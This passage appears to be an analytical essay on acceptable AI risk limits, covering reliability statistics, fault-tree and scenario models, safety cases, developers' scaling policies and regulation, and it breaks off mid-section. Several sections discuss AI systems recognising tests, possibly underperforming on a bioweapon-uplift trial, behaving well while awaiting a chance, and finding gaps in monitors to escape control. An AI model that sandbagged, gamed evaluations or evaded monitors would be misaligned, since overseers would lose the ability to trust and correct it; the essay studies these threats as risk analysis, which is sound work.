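Testers usually fix the faults they find, so the final program should fail less often than it did during testing. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early, and the rest get steadily harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini found in test data from a command and control system that making the average time between failures 3.7 times as long had taken nearly twelve times as much testing.

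Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing six bugs had cut a program's failure rate to below 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the failure rate they wanted after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers often make hardware reliable by installing spares, because two pumps in separate rooms rarely wear out at the same moment. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion.

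It is doubtful that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Testers also can't easily check for independence at such low failure rates. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, they could test for a year, see no shared failures and still underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

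The plan to have one AI system supervise another depends on much the same assumption, but systems trained on similar data could easily miss the same problems.

### What aviation does instead

Aviation regulators have largely accepted that they cannot verify software by counting failures. According to Littlewood and Strigini, their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour excludes software faults. The industry's software standard, DO-178, also set no failure rate, because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating one. Manufacturers instead follow and document a strict process for writing and checking the code.

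*Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified. Other industries have the same difficulty. The international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, it also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

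The DO-178 certification process seems to have worked well. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft due to a failure in software certified under it. But that is true only if "failure" means that the software departed from its specification. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Checking an AI system against a specification would offer even less protection, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of the system's aims.

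Under British nuclear inspection guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was programmed. If the plant needed better protection, they had to add safety mechanisms that did not depend on the software.

### Why AI is harder to test

Testers cannot measure an AI system's risk of causing extinction by waiting for extinction to happen, so they have to look for milder failures, such as an attempt to escape from a sealed computer environment. If a system behaves well in a million such tests, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3 in a million. If people then give it a billion tasks a day, it could still misbehave up to 3,000 times a day, and the tests would not show how many of those incidents could lead to catastrophe.

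Tests also have to resemble the conditions in which a system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one setting does not show how reliable it will be in another, and people use general-purpose AI in almost every setting. Levy and Perl cite research in which even trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time.

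Test results also depend on how much computation the testers use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated corporate network on which AI agents attempt a 32-step cyberattack. The agents did better the more computation they could use, with no sign of levelling off, so an agent that fails such a test may pass with more computation.

The system people use next year will probably not be the one testers studied this year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed the attack on the simulated network in none of ten attempts. The company's Mythos Preview, from April, completed it in six of ten.

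Strictly speaking, each new version restarts the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini say this applies even to small repairs, since a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. They also ask how far to trust a development method that has succeeded every time so far. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds again after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten harmless generations of AI, this formula gives a 1-in-12 chance that the next one is harmful. The risk is probably lower for a minor update, and it may be higher for a system with abilities that no earlier one had.

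Another problem is that AI systems may treat tests differently from other tasks. Anterola and colleagues note that, according to developers' own recent reports, the most advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaved better because it recognised a test, its results would be misleading, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily lead to better behaviour.

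Suppose a system behaves well in 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests. If it behaves well in those 900 only because it recognises them, the other 100 are the only useful evidence. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour then rises from 0.3% to about 3%, and even this assumes the testers can tell which 100 to count.

A system that recognises a test might also hide what it can do. Anthropic has run trials to measure how much its models help people plan how to produce a biological weapon. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 made participants' plans 1.97 times as good, just below the company's warning level of 2. Its successor seemed slightly less helpful. They think it may have recognised the trial and underperformed, but the samples were so small that the drop could be chance.

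### Reasoning about how a disaster would happen

Since testing alone cannot show that an AI system meets a strict limit, a developer has to combine it with reasoning about the possible routes to catastrophe. The main methods differ in what they need and what they produce:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and event trees | possible failures and how likely each is | a probability for the disaster, or a broad band |
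| Scenario models | scenarios, test scores and experts' estimates | expected harm per year, with a range |
| Statistical certification | an agreed failure rate and many varied inputs | a pass or a fail |
| Safety case | any relevant evidence, organised as an argument | a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use |

A *fault tree* starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from one failure and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Engineers estimate the probability of each branch and combine the estimates. A 1975 American study of reactor safety was the first to use both methods on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

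This could go wrong for AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a new system has aims that would lead it to try to escape. A monitor misses 1% of escape attempts, and the barriers behind it fail 1% of the time. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 1 in 100,000. But a capable system would choose its attempt deliberately. If it could work out which 1% of attempts the monitor misses, the monitor would be almost useless and the risk would be 1 in 1,000. If it could find the gaps in the barriers too, the risk would be close to 10%.

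Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the method, which assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Engineers can do this fairly well for a reactor's cooling system. It is harder for a language model because the model works in open-ended situations, its decisions are hard to trace, and its errors may not look like errors.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt the method to AI, and Jackson and colleagues summarise the result. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of affecting the world and the areas of life it could harm, rather than a list of its parts. They trace routes from the system to the harm and back again, write down their assumptions, and place each risk in a broad band. This should make it harder to overlook a danger. The weakest step is choosing the band, because the assessors have no record of past disasters to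 use.

### Scenario models

Murray and colleagues (2025) proposed a method with six steps, which Anterola and colleagues applied to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Assessors define scenarios, model how each would cause harm, estimate the harm without AI, choose tests that indicate dangerous abilities, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results. The central formula is

$$\text{expected harm}=N\times P\times H$$

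where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the harm from a success. The assessors give a range for each uncertain value, and a computer runs many simulations to see how widely the answer varies.

There is a lot of data on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, but stress that this figure is only an illustration because they had to supply many of the inputs themselves. Even their test data are thin, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

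For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that *N* is effectively zero. Nobody has seen one succeed from start to finish, so *P* is unknown and *H* is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no past attacks to check their estimates against.

The available tests also concentrate on the wrong stages of an attack. AI systems already score close to the maximum on questions about planning. Physically making and spreading a weapon is a bigger obstacle for attackers, and few agreed tests measure how much AI helps with that. Anterola and colleagues therefore described the evidence needed before setting a limit and left the number blank.

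They did not attempt a risk model for AI that automates AI research, which Christiano fears could lead to loss of control, because it has no historical precedent. Instead, they proposed a trigger that would apply if a model caused AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Researchers could check this more easily than a probability of extinction, but it measures the pace of progress rather than the danger.

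The weakest step in these models is getting from a test score to a probability in the real world. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend using a *Bayesian network*, a map of causes and effects in which each probability depends on the ones before it. Assessors can update it with new evidence. It represents the links between steps better than multiplying the steps' probabilities together, but experts have to supply many more numbers.

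Misalignment is even harder to model. In the cyber model, the attackers are people, and crime surveys give some idea of how many there are and how often they succeed. Nobody has comparable figures for AI systems that try to take control.

### What experts can supply

Where data are lacking, these models rely on expert judgment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgments from 272 AI experts in 37 countries. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

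The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it takes practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe for some of the risks they rated highly.

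| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

With business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

These catastrophes fall far short of extinction. The definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A million people is one in 8,000 of those alive. The financial threshold is even lower in practice, since Anterola and colleagues used an estimate of annual cybercrime losses that is five times as large. An expert could therefore put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 10%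 and still think extinction impossible.

A 9% chance of a catastrophe over five years would give each person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 440,000 if the catastrophe killed exactly a million people at random. That is well within HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe killed everybody, the yearly risk would be almost 2%, far above the ceiling.

Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may have overestimated the danger. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, the estimated probability of one by 2030 was only 0.01 to 0.35%. That much stricter definition explains some of the gap between the two sets of estimates, but nobody can say how much.

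The study gives a 95% interval of 17 to 26% for the risk from dangerous capabilities. That range shows how much the average might change with another group of similar experts, but not how far all of them might be wrong. A regulator would need to know that before treating the figure as a measurement.

### A statistical certificate

Under Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the system must handle. For a car's emergency braking system, the developer would then take photographs of pedestrians and alter each one many times to simulate glare or a scratched lens. For each altered image, the developer would record how confident the system was in the wrong answer it rated most likely.

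If these scores follow a bell curve, the curve's tail gives the chance that a wrong answer would get the highest score, even if that never happened in the sample. The developer averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the limit. Inspectors don't need to see inside the system, so they could use the scheme on a company's secret model.

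Assuming the scores follow a bell curve lets the developer estimate failures too rare to appear in the test, but this is the scheme's weakest step. A curve can fit the middle of the data well and be badly wrong about the extremes, where the rare failures are. When language models are tested with random typing errors, their scores often don't follow a bell curve.

Levy and Perl report that the method can still be accurate in such cases, and in one check it was off by only 0.17 percentage points. That accuracy would be excellent for most purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

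The margin for sampling error is a problem too. Levy and Perl explain that developers can use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples they need to certify a one-in-a-billion failure rate with 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. Shrinking the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion samples. Their braking example is a plan without measured results, so it does not show that any real system could pass.

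The certificate would also cover only accidental errors under the agreed conditions. It would not rule out misalignment, because a misaligned system could pursue the wrong aim very reliably.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* can draw on all these methods. The developer states a claim, for example that a system will not escape human control in a particular use. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can challenge a specific step instead of accepting or rejecting a general assurance.

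The easiest safety case to check is that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. If it cannot carry out the necessary steps even with expert help and a large budget, its aims hardly matter. That argument stops working as systems improve. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would hold against a system able to look for gaps in them, or that the system would never try to get past them. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it would never try, because a misaligned system could behave well while waiting for a better chance.

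Combining different kinds of evidence also helps less than a developer might hope. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a successful development method and a long test without failures together justify more confidence in a product than either one alone, but not dramatically more.

Mathematical proof is not a complete answer either, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and reality may differ from that description. The weakest step in many safety cases is therefore the assumption that nobody has left anything out. As with the collider studies, the chance of a mistake in the argument also limits what a safety case can show.

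### How much precision is possible

A developer could reasonably claim a very low risk for a system that is plainly too weak to be dangerous. For a system that might be able to take control, none of these methods supports a figure as low as one in a million. The nuclear inspectors would not accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for software far simpler than a modern AI system. It would be surprising if anyone could justify a stronger claim about a powerful AI system's good behaviour.

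A careful assessor might distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk, but no one can now come close to distinguishing HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year from Russell's 1 in 100 million. The choice between those two limits still matters morally, but no developer could currently show that its system meets either.

It is much easier to show that a system exceeds a limit than to show that it meets one. Suppose the limit is one escape attempt per million tests. A system that just met the limit would have only a 0.1% chance of making an attempt in the first 1,000 tests, so a single attempt in those tests would be strong evidence that its true rate was higher. A thousand tests without an attempt would show only that the rate was below about 0.3%.

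### The burden of proof

Littlewood and Strigini discuss the objection that a requirement too strict to check is more useful in future lawsuits than for safety, but they think such requirements can still make sense. Aviation's limit of one in a billion is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. The limit reflects how much protection people want, and it remains a reasonable goal even if engineers can't measure whether they have reached it. A designer who knows that the software's reliability is unproven can add other protection or decide not to rely on the software.

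When nobody can show whether an AI system meets a risk limit, the limit's effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the evidence about a new system is compatible with any annual risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10. The developer can go ahead if the regulator has to prove that the system exceeds the limit, but must wait if the developer has to prove that the system meets it. Changing the limit to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 would not change either outcome.

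There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, as British safety law does when a company wants to leave out a precaution. If a regulator wrongly stops a safe system, people lose some of its benefits for a time and the developer can return with better evidence, but nobody can correct the mistake of allowing a system that kills everyone. The developer also controls the system and the records of its training, so it is best placed to produce new evidence.

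But a burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and a government that wants a ban should say so. An impossible standard also gives developers little reason to do better research, and may tempt them to write documents that sound more confident than their research justifies.

These objections are strong against a rule that demands proof today that the risk is no more than 1 in 100 million, but weaker against one that asks for proof in stages. A regulator could first require good evidence that a system lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Developers can already gather much of that evidence, and many use capability thresholds for a related purpose. Once a system has those abilities, the regulator could require several safeguards that work in different ways. It could also cap the credit it gives to each, as the nuclear inspectors did with software, so that a developer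 could not arrive at a tiny risk estimate by multiplying optimistic guesses.

A regulator could also accept good practice in place of proof, as aviation regulators did. They could rely on good practice because a crash would reveal a bad one while there was still time to change it. If an AI system could kill everyone, people would find out whether the practice was good enough only by taking the risk.

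## What AI developers and laws accept now

AI developers mostly decide how much risk to accept by testing what their systems can do, then describing the remaining danger in words such as "low". Anthropic's current safety policy gives no probability of catastrophe at which a company would have to stop. Neither does the European Union's code of practice or California's main law on advanced AI.

### Compute, capability and risk

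Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk". Developers can forecast this number early in development, but it is only loosely related to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

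A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers can check for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, and a company can require extra safeguards once a model has that ability. But the same ability is more dangerous when there are many would-be attackers and defences are weak.

A *risk threshold* sets the maximum probability of a harm of a given severity. Regulators set such thresholds for chemical plants. That probability is what matters to the people exposed, but a risk threshold is the hardest of these limits to check.

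Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that an AI system permanently escapes human control. Researchers conclude that a system could do this only if it could break out of a secure data centre unaided, so that ability becomes the capability threshold. They estimate a 1% yearly chance that a system with this ability would make a serious attempt to escape. The developer then needs safeguards that would stop at least 99 in 100 such attempts.

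A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company that has already built an expensive model to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. It also allows the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons to be compared on the same scale. But a company that has to stay below the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and this is easy to do because the risk is so uncertain.

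Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking a release. This is sensible while risk estimates are so poor, but it leaves the company much of the freedom the limit was meant to remove, because managers can still approve a release after seeing that the estimated risk is over the threshold.

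### What has changed since 2024

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, three AI companies had published policies with capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later compared 12 companies' policies. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found that nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development.

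More companies now have policies, but these still rarely limit risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, though capability shows only that a harm is possible, not how likely it is. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Many leave out a *safety margin*, an allowance for tests that miss abilities or safeguards that work less well than expected.

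Companies also tend to judge each danger separately. If a model poses five independent risks of disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 5%. Companies seldom explain in their policies whether that total would be acceptable.

The thresholds are hard to compare, too. Anterola and colleagues set out what leading companies had published about cyberattacks:

| Company and date of policy | When the threshold applies |
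|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
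| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which takes probability into account, but the company gives no figure for "severe". A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

### What Anthropic's policy accepts

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the risk that remains after its safeguards. Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", and why.

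This is the policy's main test of acceptability. It compares costs and benefits but has no upper limit on risk like HSE's. By that kind of test, a 30% or greater chance of extinction would be acceptable in some of the economic models of AI.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report both covers models that can automate AI research and withholds important information from the public.

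For misalignment, Anthropic's policy recommends that every AI developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It does not quantify "strong" or "substantially". Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because AI systems may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

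### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The policy defined "acceptable" by whether the right safeguards were in place for each level, rather than by a stated probability.

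The company dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- *Ambiguous tests.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.
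- *Politics.* Governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- *Safeguards that one company cannot build.* The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest level of security against theft of a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act because the tests were ambiguous. That ambiguity is a weaker reason for Anthropic to give up its own binding commitments, because it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway. The lack of adequate safeguards is a more serious problem, since a promise to wait for them could have meant stopping indefinitely. But a limit on risk is supposed to stop a company when nobody knows how to make its system safe enough.

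Anthropic could have kept the promise but defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and admitting the change was more honest.

Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Readers of a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed about how firm the earlier promise had been. One commenter granted that an early description of such policies didn't explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but he thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as no longer binding whenever rivals carried on.

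Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

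Neither promise applies when careless rivals are close behind, which may be when the overall danger is greatest. In that case the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

### What "low" means

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same model as the public Fable 5.2, but available only to approved organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic rated its misalignment risk "low". This sounds reassuring, but it is a worse rating than the company gave its models earlier in the year:

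| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | very low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that called the risk of Mythos 5 "low" when the main text called it "very low". By September, "low" was the intended rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company released the model anyway, and its policy specifies no rating that would have prevented the release.

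The ratings cover particular models and not the future of AI, so they do not contradict Hubinger's much higher estimate for the next decade.

The policy doesn't assign probabilities to these words. The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) show how the company builds up a rating. They describe strong hidden abilities as "unlikely", severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

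Reasonable readers could turn those words into very different numbers. The example below assumes that a catastrophe requires the misalignment, the hidden abilities and a failure of the safeguards, and that the three chances can be multiplied.

| | Worried reader | Relaxed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("very unlikely") | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hidden abilities ("unlikely") | 20% | 5% |
| Safeguards fail (success "somewhat likely") | 40% | 25% |
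| Chance of catastrophic harm | 1 in 250 | 1 in 80,000 |

These figures are invented, and the harm need not be extinction. But the two results differ by a factor of 320, and one is above and the other below 1 in 10,000, HSE's yearly limit on risk to a member of the public. Someone who knows only that a risk is "low" cannot tell whether it would meet an industrial limit.

Outsiders have checked some of these judgments. METR's reviewers concluded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could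 veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 was low, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". On LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, noted that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is hard to know how far to trust the good results.

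Deciding whether a model has met a capability threshold also takes judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two triggers. One is a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The other trigger is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automation. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to the company's decision that the threshold had not been met.

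The company has a defence in the policy's wording. Since July, the policy has specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. It also means AI could come to do most of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as other factors slowed progress enough to compensate.

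### When every developer adds only a little

Companies also defend their decisions by citing *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. This is often fair for cyberattacks, because criminals attacked computers long before AI existed and a developer is not responsible for all cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues recommend the measure for such existing dangers. They contrast these with new risks such as rogue AI, which have no earlier level of danger to subtract.

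Suppose that five developers each run a system with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a regulator allows any system to add up to one percentage point to the existing risk. With four systems running, the yearly risk is 3.9%. The fifth raises it to

$$1-0.99^5\approx 4.9\%$$

The fifth developer has added slightly less than one percentage point of risk and passes, as do the other four. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person now faces a risk about 490 times HSE's ceiling.

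The test is even weaker when systems can substitute for one another. Suppose all five models would give a terrorist the same help with a biological weapon. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, even though the five together may have made an attack far more likely. This problem applies less to misalignment, because each company's system could escape control separately.

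A company can also choose a convenient baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models as possible baselines. If each new model poses only 10% more risk than the one before, the 25th successor is almost eleven times as risky as the original. European transport regulation avoids this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

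Anthropic has rules for using this argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. These rules are useful because they make the reasoning visible, but approval by one company's board does not limit the risk from all five companies.

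### If one company stops

The developers' best reply is that no single company controls the total risk. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind has written that its framework protects society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection, and OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour through marginal risk, meaning the risk its own systems add.

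The argument has some force, because a misaligned system built by a rival would kill the careful company's staff and customers too. But it depends on what the rival would do. Suppose the careful company's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's has a 15% chance:

| What happens | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| The careful company builds first, and this stops the rival | 10% |
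| The careful company holds back, and the rival builds | 15% |
| The careful company holds back, and the rival is only 50% likely to build | 7.5% |
| Both build, and the risks are independent | 23.5% |

Going ahead lowers the risk only if the rival would otherwise be more than two-thirds likely to build its system, and the careful company's system would stop the rival or make the rival's system much safer. If the rival would build either way, a second dangerous system adds to the danger. A company that relies on this argument should therefore explain how being first would protect anyone. For example, it might use its lead to develop safety methods that others would adopt.

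Koessler and colleagues also point out that if companies include in the baseline the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Every company that carries on also gives its rivals more reason to think that restraint is pointless. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer's pause makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

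The competition argument, that no developer can safely stop alone, is about what a single company should do, and it doesn't make the total risk tolerable. If it is correct, it is a reason for a limit that binds all developers. Anthropic accepts this and recommends that third parties judge every leading developer's safety case.

### What Europe and California require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to how dangerous industries manage risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the code calls for criteria for accepting risk and for a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that someone might get around or switch off.

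Under the code, a company needs a criterion for acceptable risk but can choose how strict to make it. In American aviation, by contrast, the FAA decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen. The code lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", as a score, or as a range of probabilities and damages. Its example of a numerical estimate, "X-Y%", uses placeholders instead of numbers.

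California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues summarise its definition as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. (Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, because its own policy uses a looser definition of catastrophe.)

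California's definition specifies how bad an event must be but not how likely it may be. HSE's limit on societal risk also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency. California's definition also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction.

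## Who is entitled to set the limit

The companies that build the most advanced AI mostly decide for themselves how much risk it may impose on everyone else. Whether they are entitled to do so, and who might have a better claim, depends partly on when it is acceptable to endanger people without asking them. Philosophers usually study that question through ordinary activities such as driving, which do not put all of humanity at risk.

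### Why everyone's consent cannot be required

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart condition. But surgeons have to ask the patient first, and nobody has asked the eight billion people whom a misaligned superintelligence might kill.

Requiring everyone's agreement would not work as a general rule, though, because people would block each other until hardly anything was allowed. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that each resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, because every car slightly raises the chance of a fatal accident. Neighbours could also veto one another's coal fires because of the smoke.

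A right not to be put at risk faces the same difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Its defenders can say that it applies only above a certain probability. But Robert Nozick observed that traditional theories of rights treat even the theft of a pin as a violation, so they have no principled way to call some probabilities too small to count. Hansson concludes that the cut-off would have to come from outside the theory. Defenders can instead let people impose risks if they compensate the victims. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both answers, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can justify a threshold.

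Hansson keeps the right but asks what can override it. In simplified form, he considers these rules:

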